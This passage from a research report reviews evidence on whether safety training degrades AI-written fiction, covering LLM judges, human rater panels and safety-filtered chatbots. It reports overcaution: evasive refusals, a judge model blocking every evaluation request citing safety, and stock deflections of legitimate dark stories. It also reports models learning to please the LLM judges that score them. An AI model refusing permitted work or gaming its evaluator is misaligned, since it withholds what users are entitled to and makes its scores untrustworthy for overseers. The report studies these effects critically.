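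An automated judge's bias toward gentle endings is a worse problem here than in most comparisons of models. If two versions of an assistant differ in how well they do algebra, the bias probably affects both equally. If they differ in their safety training, the bias concerns the same trait as the experiment. The judge's overall accuracy won't reveal the bias either. If the bolder story deserves to win half the pairs, a judge could be right 61% of the time on those and 85% on the rest, and still average a respectable 73%.

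The best evidence for such a bias concerns refusals. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, used 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt and choose between two models' replies. He had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs. A classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled replies separated ethical refusals, based on harm or morality, from technical ones, based on a stated inability, such as being unable to look up today's news.

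| | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusals: wins | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusals: losses | 51% | 50% | 58% |
| Ethical refusals: ties | 41% | 19% | 15% |
| Ethical refusals: wins per loss | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Technical refusals: wins per loss | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

The rise from 8% to 31% exaggerates the difference between users and GPT-4o, because users declared far more ties and ethical refusals lost at nearly the same rate with both. Wins per loss is a fairer comparison, and ethical refusals still had almost four times as many wins per loss with GPT-4o as with users. Pasch also adjusted for the reply's length, its similarity to the prompt and the type of reply it was compared with. After this adjustment, an ethical refusal lowered a reply's chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. A technical refusal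 lowered it by 20, 20 and 29 points, respectively.

Users penalised a moral objection more than an admission of inability, and both LLM judges did the reverse. Neither a general preference for refusals nor a tendency to avoid ties easily explains this reversal. Pasch attributes it to companies training these models to value caution, which leads them to rate an ethical refusal as good behaviour. He did not test the cause, which would require judges that differ only in their safety training.

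Other work supports the human side of Pasch's result. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that, of the response strategies shown, participants reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. Pasch's companion paper, *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), found that users were more forgiving when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as when it involved illegal content. Pasch takes no position on whether users or judges are right about refusals. But human raters define quality when measuring the quality cost, so a judge that disagrees with them is wrong.

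His data cover chat in general, and he used only two judges, both since overtaken by newer models. Refusals are also easier to detect than softening because they are explicit. An LLM judge might score "I can't help with that" leniently and still mark down a weak ending, or it might score the weak ending higher. The villain scores of Yi and colleagues also came from LLM judges, so they carry the same uncertainty. Resolving it would require human ratings of softened and unsoftened versions of the same stories.

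Such a bias could also come from sources other than safety training. Fein and colleagues looked for features that separated winning from losing stories in the LitBench data. Warm depictions of close family were associated with winning, and vivid depictions of pain, illness or death with losing, though dark humour and wit were also associated with winning. These findings are tentative because the model behind them predicted only 61% of the results, but they suggest that a reward model trained on Reddit votes could mark down the poisoner for reasons unrelated to any safety policy.

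Models can also learn the preferences of the LLM judges that score them. *SPARD* (Zhi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, on prompts that included creative writing. A model trained this way and then tested by a similar judge scores higher for matching the judge's preferences, whether or not a reader would notice any improvement.

The apparent size of a safety effect can change several-fold depending on the judge. Lipphardt (2026) used both human annotators and LLM judges to compare replies from chatbot websites with replies from the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers use. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting round internet censorship, the test used 100 sensitive statements. With GPT-4o as the judge, moderated replies were 2 times as common on Gemini's website as through its API. With a Claude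 model as the judge, they were 7 times as common. For ChatGPT, the ratios were 1.4 and 15.6. Filters and hidden instructions may differ between a website and an API, so these ratios don't isolate the effect of safety training.

Lantern reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash, the intended third judge, blocked every request to evaluate the replies, citing safety. An automated judge of fiction might also block requests to score the darkest stories. Leaving those stories out would hide part of any quality cost, as leaving out refusals does.

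### What automated scores can support

Automated scoring is cheap, other researchers can repeat it, and it can find patterns across more stories than any human panel could read. It can also be more precise. In Singh and colleagues' originality scores, the automated interval from 960 pairs ran from −0.123 to −0.032, about a quarter as wide as the human interval from 50 pairs. A small human panel can easily miss a loss of a tenth of a point, so the automated result would have been much better if the automated judges and people had measured the same thing.

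Automated scoring is most reliable when the question has a fairly clear answer. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) used three LLM judges to check translations and summaries of legal material. The judges agreed almost perfectly on which replies were refusals (0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and quite well on which carried a warning or disclaimer (0.75 to 0.80). They could not score sanitised wording consistently and agreed only roughly on quality, so the study excluded both measures. Sanitised wording in a translation is similar to softening in a story. A study of fiction could therefore use a program to count refusals and perhaps added warnings, but it would need people to identify softened plots.

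Automated judges can agree with each other and still disagree with people, so it makes sense to check a judge against human labels before using it widely. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared GPT-5.5's labels for types of refusal with human labels on 100 examples, found moderate to high agreement, and then used GPT-5.5 to label 3,200 replies. A researcher measuring a quality cost would have to run this check separately on stories from each of the two models being compared, because a judge can be accurate on average and still favour one of them.

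Word counts and LLM judges can also help decide which stories people should read. A program could search 10,000 stories for sudden confessions and last-minute rescues and pass the few hundred it flags to human readers. The readers would also need a random sample of the unflagged stories to estimate how much softening the program had missed.

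## What readers judge, and which readers

A human panel needs a question to answer, and "Which is better?" can mean several things. Suppose two models each write four lines about a grandmother's kitchen. The first poem is:

> The kettle hums, the window glows,  
> her apron hangs behind the door,  
> and every child who visits knows  
> there's always room for just one more.

The second is:

> She kept the good knife in the bread,  
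> handle up, so we would have to ask.  
> We found it there the week she died,  
> the loaf gone hard around it like a cast.

Most readers would probably call the first poem more pleasant and the second more original, much as West and Potts's raters did with poems by assistants and a base model. When asked which poem they prefer, readers have to decide for themselves how much each quality should count.

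The table applies seven criteria to the story of the unrepentant poisoner. The last column is a guess at how each score would change if the model made him confess on the last page.

| Criterion | Question for the reader | Likely effect of the confession |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which version would you rather read? | Depends on the reader |
| Pleasantness | How agreeable is it to read? | Rises |
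| Originality | How unlike other stories is it? | Falls, since repentance is a familiar ending |
| Craft | How skilful are the sentences, pacing and dialogue? | Little change |
| Coherence | Do the parts fit together? | Falls if nothing has prepared for the confession |
| Emotional effect | How strongly does it affect you? | Uncertain, since relief replaces dread |
| Fidelity | Does it do what the request asked? | Falls |

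Readers need to see the request to judge whether a story follows it. Someone who reads only the story can't know, for example, that the request called for a poisoner who feels no regret.

Researchers have often asked raters about qualities that safety training is unlikely to damage. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) surveyed 45 papers that paid crowdworkers to judge stories, puns and similar text. The most common criterion, used in 19 papers, was fluency or grammar, which a softened story can still satisfy. It was followed by overall quality (12), relevance to the prompt (10), coherence (9) and likability (4). Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, also cite earlier findings that scores on different criteria often rise and fall together, perhaps because raters confuse the criteria.

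### Expert consensus and how to measure it

In the psychologist Teresa Amabile's consensual assessment technique, experts in a field judge works independently, without a preset definition of creativity or a list of criteria. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) describes the technique as based on the premise that the collective judgment of experts is the most valid measure of creativity in their field. To compare two models, a researcher could give several poets the same unlabelled poems and average their scores. The average wouldn't show which quality had changed, and it would mean little if the poets were judging different things, so the method depends on showing that they agree.

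The share of works on which judges agree is a poor measure, because people who answer at random agree some of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if someone reassigned all the ratings at random. Alpha is 0 when people agree as often as expected by chance, and it can fall below 0 if they agree less often than that.

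Suppose two poets each say whether ten poems are original, and they disagree about two of them, so D_o is 0.2. If half of their 20 answers are "yes", shuffling would produce disagreement on about 53% of poems, and alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.526, or 0.62. If 18 of the 20 answers are "yes", shuffling would produce disagreement on only 19%, and alpha is −0.06. The poets agreed on eight poems out of ten in both cases. (On a rating scale, alpha can also treat 1 against 5 as a bigger disagreement than 4 against 5. Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa apply a similar correction to answers that fall into categories.)

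Alpha tends to be low when the works are similar, even if raters read them carefully. Two models that differ only in safety training may write most of their stories about equally well, so a low alpha in such a study wouldn't prove that the raters were careless.

### Fourteen tests for a short story

Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted expert judgments that would also show where a story failed. They borrowed four headings from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which score people's ideas for fluency (how many), flexibility (how varied), originality (how unusual) and elaboration (how detailed). Eight experts, including professors of creative writing and a screenwriter, proposed 126 measures under these headings. The researchers merged them into 14 yes-or-no questions about a finished story, each answered with a written reason.

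They then took 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and had each of three models write a story from a one-sentence summary of each plot. Ten new experts, including lecturers, literary agents and writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree, judged the 48 stories without being told who or what had written them. Three experts read each story. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers, with Fleiss' kappa in the last column.

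| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency: coherence | 22.2 | 33.3 | 55.6 | 91.7 | 0.27 |
| Fluency: pacing | 8.3 | 52.8 | 61.1 | 94.4 | 0.39 |
| Fluency: balance of scene and summary | 8.3 | 50.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 0.27 |
| Fluency: language and literary devices | 5.6 | 36.1 | 13.9 | 88.9 | 0.37 |
| Fluency: ending | 8.3 | 19.4 | 33.3 | 91.7 | 0.48 |
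| Flexibility: balance of inner life and action | 16.7 | 19.4 | 36.1 | 91.7 | 0.32 |
| Flexibility: perspectives, including unlikeable ones | 8.3 | 16.7 | 19.4 | 72.2 | 0.44 |
| Flexibility: surprising but fitting turns | 11.1 | 19.4 | 30.6 | 88.9 | 0.39 |
| Originality: form | 2.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 63.9 | 0.41 |
| Originality: absence of cliché | 2.8 | 44.4 | 19.4 | 91.7 | 0.40 |
| Originality: theme and content | 0.0 | 19.4 | 11.1 | 75.0 | 0.66 |
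| Elaboration: setting | 16.7 | 41.7 | 58.3 | 94.4 | 0.33 |
| Elaboration: characters | 8.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 61.1 | 0.31 |
| Elaboration: subtext | 2.8 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 88.9 | 0.66 |
| Average of all 14 tests | 8.7 | 27.9 | 30.0 | 84.7 | 0.41 |

The experts agreed only moderately on individual tests but much more closely on how many tests a story passed (correlation 0.69). They agreed most on original themes and subtext, while the volunteers in Singh and colleagues' experiment barely agreed on originality. Expertise may explain part of that contrast, but differences are also far easier to see between a *New Yorker* story and one by GPT-3.5 than between two stories by the same model.

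Two of the tests concern faults that people often blame on safety training. One is whether a story presents unlikeable characters' perspectives convincingly. The other is about endings, which experts failed for reasons that included moralistic conclusions and unrealistic happy endings. But the models also did badly on form, cliché and metaphor, which have no obvious connection with harm. The experiment compared finished assistants with professional authors, so it can't separate the effects of safety training from those of the rest of post-training, or even from the limits of the base model.

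The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage in some ways. To match the length of the originals, the researchers had the models expand their stories up to 20 times, which may have hurt the pacing. When asked afterwards to guess who wrote each story, the experts attributed more than 80% of the GPT stories to AI, and that suspicion could have affected their answers to the tests. Chakrabarty and colleagues also warn that the tests reflect Western, "highbrow" literary taste. The poisoner's monologue might lose a mark for keeping to a single viewpoint, even if that was the point of the story.

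The same three models also served as judges on the tests. Their average agreement with the experts' majority verdict (Cohen's kappa) was 0.016 for GPT-3.5, 0.035 for GPT-4 and −0.006 for Claude, roughly what guessing would produce. Those models date from 2023, and judges trained for the purpose have since done better. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) started from more than 4,000 story pairs labelled by professional screenwriters and trained a judge that agreed with human verdicts 68% of the time. If guessing would be right half the time, that corresponds to a kappa of 0.36, which is a real improvement, though the judge still got almost a third of the verdicts wrong.

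### Crowdworkers and untrained readers

Each expert reading in *Art or Artifice?* took about half an hour and cost $20, whereas Karpinska and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, 20 cents per story. The researchers collected ratings of 200 passages by Reddit users and matching passages by GPT-2, an early language model, all at most 150 words long. Workers who saw only one kind of passage gave the human and GPT-2 writing similar average scores. A group of English teachers could tell the two apart, and workers also rated the human passages higher when they saw both together.

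Some workers had barely read the text. One worker's median time was 13 seconds per story, about a quarter of the fastest teacher's, and on average about 42% of ratings came from workers whose median was under 40 seconds. The results also changed when new workers with the same qualifications rated the same human-written passages on three different days. For relevance to the prompt, alpha was 0.27 on the first day, 0.02 on the second and 0.26 on the third. For likability, it was 0.11 on the first day and no higher than 0.07 on the other two. A researcher who tested two models on different days could therefore mistake a difference between workers for a difference in the writing.

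The teachers took longer over GPT-2's passages than over the human ones and agreed less about them, so strange text is hard to judge even for experts.

Untrained readers can miss things in a text even when they are paid and carefully screened. Clark and colleagues paid 780 people to say whether short passages came from a person or a model, and rejected work with vague or copied explanations. Readers were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3; guessing would give 50%. For stories alone, accuracy was 62% with GPT-2 and 48% with GPT-3. In their explanations, readers cited form, such as spelling and tone, nearly twice as often as content, and they used the same features to argue for opposite answers. Showing readers three practice examples with the correct answers raised overall accuracy with GPT-3 to 55%, with the largest gain for stories.

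Similar results exist for poetry. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* cites studies in which people did little better than chance at telling AI poems from human ones, even when they felt sure. But identifying the author is a different task from judging quality. A reader who can't tell which poem a machine wrote can still have a firm opinion about how good each one is, so a test of quality has to ask readers about quality directly.

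### Experts and lay readers before and after fine-tuning

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) showed the same passages to experts and ordinary readers. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all MFA students or graduates, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. Each writer received 20 excerpts from the chosen author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what the passage should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as a prompt.

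For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on that author's books. They cut each book into passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the model to turn the description back into the passage. They left out the passage that the human writers had to imitate. On average, this training used 583 times as much text as the prompts did.

The 28 writers and 131 college-educated lay readers, the latter recruited online in the United States and Britain, then judged pairs of human and AI passages. The writers never judged their own work. Three writers and five lay readers judged each pair without knowing where the passages came from, and the majority decided. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage.

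| | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better writing, prompted models (150 pairs) | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Better writing, fine-tuned GPT-4o (90 pairs) | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted models | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 81.1% | 80.0% |

Before fine-tuning, experts strongly preferred the human writing and lay readers did not. Lay readers preferred the AI writing in 84 of 150 pairs (56%), and coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. That is weak support for the claim in the paper's abstract that lay judges consistently preferred AI writing. After fine-tuning, experts preferred the AI writing, also by a fairly narrow margin of 56 pairs to 34, but this was a large change from their first verdict. The change wasn't just a result of dropping the two other models, because experts had preferred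 prompted GPT-4o in only 12% of its comparisons, and fine-tuning raised that share about fivefold.

The judges' reasons help explain the original gap. Lay readers praised writing that flowed or was easy to follow. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences. Another pair of passages described a man sending a defensive email to his friends and colleagues. An expert liked the version full of internet slang because it let the character's voice through, while a lay reader rejected it because the slang made it hard to follow. Two experts comparing imitations of the French writer Annie Ernaux independently objected to one that kept explaining the narrator's embarrassment about class. They preferred one in which the narrator watches another girl eat yogurt and remarks that she didn't yet know what yogurt was.

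Fine-tuning may have improved experts' opinion of GPT-4o's writing by removing clichés and ornate wording, as Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest. If so, post-training had not destroyed GPT-4o's ability to write in ways that experts admire. But the result doesn't show where the clichés and ornate wording came from, because the researchers trained a finished assistant on novels without removing any safety training. The new training could have overridden tendencies learned from safety examples, raters' preferences, or ordinary office prose.

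The experiment also tested a narrow skill. The instructions supplied the events of each passage, so a model had to invent little, and passages of a few hundred words are too short to show whether it can sustain a plot. The human writers were imitating someone else and may write better in their own voices. They were also the only expert judges, and all of them lived in the United States. In interviews after the study, one admitted to looking "primarily for just readability", so the experts may not always have applied the standards they would have defended.

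### When disagreement is error and when it is taste

In the quality comparisons, agreement (kappa) was 0.41 to 0.67 among Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experts and 0.07 to 0.22 among lay readers. Some low agreement is due to rater error. *COMPASS (2022)*, a paper about a tool for novelists, cites an experiment in which crowdworkers judging text written to fill gaps in stories did little better than chance on an attention-check question. The 13-second readings on Mechanical Turk are another example.

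Random error makes a result less precise, but adding readers can reduce it. If one story in a pair is better and each reader has a 60% chance of picking it, a majority of five independent readers will pick it 68% of the time.

Adding more readers doesn't remove a difference of taste. Suppose half of a panel gives the poisoner's original ending a 7 and the confession a 3, and the other half does the reverse. Both endings average 5, which hides the large difference that every reader saw. Both readers of the email passage, for example, noticed the slang but disagreed about whether it belonged.

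Asking the same people to judge some of the stories again a few weeks later would help to separate careless answers from settled tastes, since settled tastes would mostly stay the same. It also helps to check whether disagreement follows a known difference between readers, such as training in writing or a liking for crime fiction. Readers' written reasons are useful too, although people can invent a reason after choosing.

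### Whose standard should count

The case for experts is partly practical, because they agree with each other more often and point to particular sentences, so a study can detect a smaller difference with fewer judgments. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation (2022)*, a survey of evaluation methods, cites evidence that crowdworkers can judge some aspects of a text but struggle with others, such as its usefulness. Experts are also closer to the people most likely to complain about safety training, such as novelists who need a convincing murderer and would not be satisfied with an apology that the average reader liked.

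Li and colleagues, who traced one model's fiction through four checkpoints, cite evidence that annotators systematically prefer familiar text. If preference optimisation has already taught a model to write that way, a lay panel may approve of the changes the study was meant to scrutinise.

However, most people who ask a chatbot for a story are not MFA graduates, and there seems little reason to judge a bedtime story by an MFA graduate's standards. Experts may also agree because they had similar schooling. One writer interviewed by Chakrabarty and Dhillon compared the "homogenizing voice of AI" to the effect of American MFA programmes, and another said that many students arrive having read the same books. Poets who all learned to distrust rhyme would agree closely about the first kitchen poem, but their high alpha would not be evidence that its intended readers were wrong to like it.

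The choice of readers should depend on the claim being tested. Ordinary readers are the right judges of whether safety training makes a general assistant's stories less enjoyable, while experienced writers are better judges of whether it makes the assistant less useful for serious fiction. A study that uses both panels should report their scores separately, because an average may describe neither group. In the experiment with prompted models, experts chose the AI passage 17% of the time and lay readers chose it 56% of the time, which averages to about 37%.

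## Experiments that change only the safety component

A few experiments come close to changing only a model's safety measures. Most of them used human judges, but none had people judge fiction. Nearly all date from 2020 to 2024 and tested models much weaker than today's, so their results are dated, but they still offer evidence of how safety measures can make replies worse.

### One chatbot, made safe in several ways

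In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook built safer versions of one chatbot, BlenderBot, and asked people which they would rather talk to. The original had 2.7 billion parameters and no safety training. It was trained on Reddit discussions and then on smaller collections of friendlier conversations.

Some versions added a filter that changed the subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics if a message from either the user or the bot looked offensive. Another filter did the same for sensitive topics, including politics, religion, drugs and medical advice.

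Xu and colleagues trained other versions with safety "baked in". They ran a safety classifier over the training conversations and replaced the reply in each exchange it flagged. In one exchange, someone says they hate everyone, and the original reply is "I accept that I hate you too." The replacement is a suggestion to talk about Party City, a chain of party shops. A variant of this method used a stock apology for every replacement, beginning "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say."

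People then chatted normally with each bot. Crowdworkers read two of these conversations, one with a safer version and one with the original, and answered "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" In a separate test, people judged whether each version replied acceptably in 180 conversations designed to provoke offensive replies.

| Version | Raters who preferred it to the original | Acceptable replies when goaded | Changes of subject in ordinary chats |
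|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 55.0% | – |
| Safety filter | 45% | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Safety filter trained on hostile chats | 47% | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| Topic filter | 37% (significant) | 73.3% | 8.0% |
| Safety filter and topic filter | 50% | 92.2% | 8.0% |
| Baked in, stock apology | 40% (significant) | – | – |
| Baked in, change of subject | 46% | 75.6% | 0.0% |
| The same, with a different classifier | 49% | 78.3% | 0.5% |
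| The same, trained from scratch | 45% | 68.3% | 0.0% |

Xu and colleagues concluded that a chatbot can be both safe and engaging. Only the topic filter and the stock apology lost by a statistically significant margin. But the test could easily have missed a modest loss. A 40% share of the votes was significant and a 45% share was not, so if each comparison had a similar number of votes, that number was between about 100 and 380. With 200 votes, a 46% share is compatible with a true share anywhere from 39% to 53%. All three versions trained to change the subject fell slightly below half, so a small loss is at least as plausible as none.

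The ratings also came almost entirely from conversations that did not trigger the safety training. The second baked-in version in the table never changed the subject in ordinary chats, but did so 66% of the time in an automated test on Reddit messages, which were far more often offensive. Raters therefore judged conversations like the 950 harmless requests in the earlier worked case. In the goading conversations, people rated safety but not engagingness, so nobody measured how annoying it was to make a grim remark and have the model change the subject.

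The stock-apology version is the best evidence here that safety training can make a bot less appealing, but its apologies seem too rare to explain the whole effect. In an automated test on polite conversations, it apologised in only 1.2% of its replies. At that rate, about 8% of chats with seven bot replies would contain an apology. Even if raters rejected all of those and split evenly on the rest, this version would have won 46% of the time, but it won only 40%. The rest of the gap could be chance, or the training could have made the bot's other replies duller.

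The topic filter's result is harder to interpret. The filter clearly lost on its own but tied when combined with a safety filter, even though both versions changed the subject in 8% of replies. Xu and colleagues could not explain the difference, so the method needs another test.

They also trained smaller models, with 400 million parameters, on data with offensive text removed. Dropping flagged messages left 70% of the Reddit data. The share of replies that a classifier labeled unsafe fell from 15.9% to 5.8%, while perplexity on polite conversations barely changed, from 17.3 to 17.2. Nobody rated these models' conversations, so we know only that the models trained on filtered data predicted ordinary chat about as well as those trained on unfiltered data.

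One small model trained from scratch to change the subject did this so often that its word overlap with human replies was only 0.072, compared with 0.153 for a model with no safety measures. Further training on ordinary conversations raised the overlap to 0.187, about the same as for the filtered models after the same further training. The overlap therefore depended heavily on how much ordinary conversation was mixed in with the safety examples.

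### Models trained only to be helpful

The closest comparison with human judges comes from Anthropic's work in 2022. In the Constitutional AI project, Bai and colleagues trained some models only to be helpful and others to be harmless as well. Both kinds started from a base model, whereas the models in their first project started from one that already imitated a polite assistant. They also used the same prompts in every reinforcement learning run, so the main remaining difference was whether the reward model had learned from judgments of harmlessness as well as helpfulness.

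Crowdworkers wrote their own side of each conversation and picked one of two replies at every turn. The researchers collected 10,274 comparisons on helpfulness and a further 8,135 across 24 checkpoints, then converted the results into Elo scores, a rating system borrowed from chess. If model A scores D points more than model B, its expected share of wins is

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of comparisons, and a lead of 100 means winning 64%.

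Bai and colleagues found that the model trained only for helpfulness scored higher on helpfulness and lower on harmlessness than the model trained for both. They show the size of the gap in graphs, but their text gives only its direction. This is direct evidence that harmlessness training in 2022 lowered the quality of responses to ordinary assistant tasks, as judged by crowdworkers. It doesn't show whether stories got worse, because the helpfulness score combines them with every other kind of request.

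The helpful-only and harmless models were far apart on harmlessness in the first project, but much closer in the second, where raters were told to penalise evasiveness. The harmless model's score fell late in training in the second project, which the researchers attribute to its growing evasiveness. They had also switched to a different supplier of crowdworkers, so the new instructions may not explain the whole change. Scores from a panel judging fiction could shift in a similar way if its instructions changed how much a refusal counted against a model.

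The harmlessness data from the first project recorded only which of two replies was worse, so it showed the model what to avoid but not what a skilful answer would look like. Bai and colleagues reasoned that "I can't answer that" was probably enough to earn a very good harmlessness score, and was easier to learn than being helpful. A model trained on such data could learn that a story with a gloating poisoner scores badly without seeing how a good writer would handle the character.

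This conflict may be smaller in larger models. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training their reward models, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model, with 13 million parameters, and by 1.5% in the largest, with 52 billion. This is only indirect evidence about writing, because reward models score replies rather than write them, but it is a reason not to assume that a large model will lose as much quality as a small one.

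At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers found models trained with the constitutional method less harmful than those trained on human judgments of harm. But when a model repeatedly rewrote its answers to remove harm, an automated helpfulness score fell. Models trained for too long could also become harsh with users or add the same comforting phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies to hostile prompts. The researchers observed these phrases in answers to provocative questions, not in fiction.

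*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, a later paper from 2023, reports further indications that training on written principles can make a model less helpful. In its experiments, this also lowered harmlessness scores, because crowdworkers were again told to penalize evasive replies.

The choice of principles seems to matter less to raters. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compared a model trained on a standard constitution with one trained on a constitution based on public input, using 500 human comparisons for each pair of models. The standard model led by 2 Elo points on helpfulness, which was not significant, and by 22 on harmlessness, which was barely significant. Those leads correspond to winning about 50.3% and 53.2% of comparisons. Both models had safety principles, so the small gap on helpfulness doesn't measure how much having any principles reduces helpfulness.

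### Safe examples in the prompt

Safety measures can also change a model's replies without training. In *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023) gave OPT-30B, an openly available model, ten sample conversations in which someone answers an offensive remark well, choosing samples similar to the current conversation. Annotators compared the model's replies with and without the samples on 150 conversations from each of two collections. Three people judged each pair and could call a tie.

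| Criterion | Collection | Without samples preferred | Tie | With samples preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosociality | ProsocialDialog | 8.7% | 20.2% | 71.1% |
| Prosociality | DiaSafety | 14.4% | 28.9% | 56.7% |
| Engagingness | ProsocialDialog | 45.8% | 18.9% | 35.3% |
| Engagingness | DiaSafety | 26.7% | 19.1% | 54.2% |
| Coherence | ProsocialDialog | 14.2% | 31.8% | 54.0% |
| Coherence | DiaSafety | 16.7% | 33.1% | 50.2% |

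Meade and colleagues conclude that making the model safer did not worsen its other qualities. Their results support this on DiaSafety but not on ProsocialDialog, where annotators found the model without the samples more engaging. The samples came from ProsocialDialog, so the model may have copied their well-meaning manner most closely there, but the researchers didn't test that explanation.

The gains in coherence may have little to do with safety either. Ten competent conversations also show a model how to hold a conversation, and they made its replies to ProsocialDialog more than a third longer on average. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a version with ten equally good conversations about a harmless topic such as gardening. Annotators also preferred the model with samples to BlenderBot3, a successor to the Facebook chatbot, but BlenderBot3 is a different model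 that was trained on safe replies, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of safety measures.

Meade and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller OPT model on safe replies mixed with ordinary conversations. The share of its replies to DiaSafety that a classifier called safe rose from 57.8% to 74.2%. In comparisons among several versions, judged by GPT-3.5, the model's average win rate fell slightly, from 42.9% to 41.9%. GPT-3.5 had instructions to consider whether replies were respectful as well as helpful, relevant and detailed, so more respectful replies could have scored about as well even if they were less interesting. The researchers found the fine-tuned replies harmless but not particularly engaging.

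### Automated tests and a parallel from factuality

More recent evidence relies on automated scores. In *Tulu 3*, leaving the safety examples out of supervised fine-tuning didn't change the smaller model's score on a test of chat replies. This is some evidence against a large loss of quality across ordinary requests, but a test of general chat could easily miss a loss that only affects dark stories.

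In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues at Huawei (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with different rewards. One reward penalised hallucinations, meaning claims that a supplied document doesn't support, and another favoured good creative writing. The experiment didn't involve harmful content, so it can't measure a quality cost as this report defines it. But because all the copies started from the same model, it gives a clearer picture of how one aim can damage another.

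| Training | Creative writing score | General score | Summaries with hallucinations | Answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.95% | 11.16% | 7.34% | 3.29% |
| Against hallucinations only | 9.74% | 5.29% | 0.72% | 0.98% |
| For writing only | 43.35% | 11.45% | 24.31% | 2.66% |
| Both, rewards averaged | 28.83% | 5.63% | 3.73% | 0.90% |
| Both, HARPO | 27.54% | 12.35% | 1.08% | 1.02% |

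Training for writing alone more than doubled the creative writing score and more than tripled hallucinations in summaries, though their rate in answers to questions fell slightly. Training against hallucinations alone cut the writing score by 43% and the general score by 53%, so the damage wasn't specific to creative writing. Some of the damage may have come from training only on summaries and factual questions, regardless of the reward.

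HARPO combined the two aims by giving the writing reward only to responses in which its judge found no hallucinations. It also began with mostly creative prompts and gradually moved to factual ones. Reversing the order raised the writing score to 34.30% but raised hallucinations in summaries from 1.08% to 9.64%. If order has a similar effect in safety training, two developers could train on the same examples in different orders and lose different amounts of writing quality.

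The exact figures deserve less weight than the overall pattern because Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once and used the same model to reward avoiding hallucinations and to count them. The copy trained only for writing also kept producing longer responses, which may have raised its writing score without making the prose better. The size of the trade-off is also a poor guide to how much safety training affects creative writing. Limiting a model to what a document supports rules out invention, whereas a harmless story can still be entirely made up.

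### No direct test on fiction

No published study appears to have trained two models that differed only in safety data and asked people to judge their fiction. The experiments with human judges tested conversation or general assistance, and HARPO's creative writing scores came from an automated test of a different aim. None of them supports a percentage estimate of how much safety training worsens stories.

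We also can't assume that the existing results apply to creative writing. Raters in these studies mostly saw either ordinary conversations, where safety training had little to change, or attempts to provoke harm, where a refusal might be the right answer. The poisoner's monologue fits neither category, because its content is dark but the request is legitimate. A model could do well in both kinds of conversation and still write the story badly.

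## Base models compared with fully trained assistants

In 2022 the comedy writer Simon Rich and two friends got access to code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model meant for writing computer code, and had it write poems. They published the poems in a book, *I Am Code*. West and Potts begin their paper with a claim by the book's editors that poems get worse as models become newer and more heavily trained. For this claim, West and Potts cite *That Other Guy*, a May 2024 episode of the radio show This American Life in which Rich reads some of the model's work to the reporter David Kestenbaum.

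Kestenbaum makes the harshest criticism in the episode, comparing public chat models to "personalityless butlers" and saying that code-davinci-002 had not been "tamed like that". When he asked ChatGPT for headlines in the style of *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, it offered one about a cat declaring martial law in a living room. The older model had written "Experts warn that war in Ukraine could become even more boring." Rich thought the older model's jokes weren't good enough to sell but were better than most people could write.

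The comparison was hardly fair, because Rich read out a few jokes from a much longer collaboration, while ChatGPT's came from a request made during the interview. The editors also steered the poems by showing the model poems it had already written in the style of poets they liked, then telling it to continue in its own voice about its hardships and its ambivalence towards humans. When they asked for a cheerful poem about humans, it wrote that it was a god and then repeated the same line indefinitely. An even newer model, also closed to the public, wrote better jokes, some of which Rich considered good enough for *The Onion*. So if the public models had become duller, their being newer was probably not the cause.

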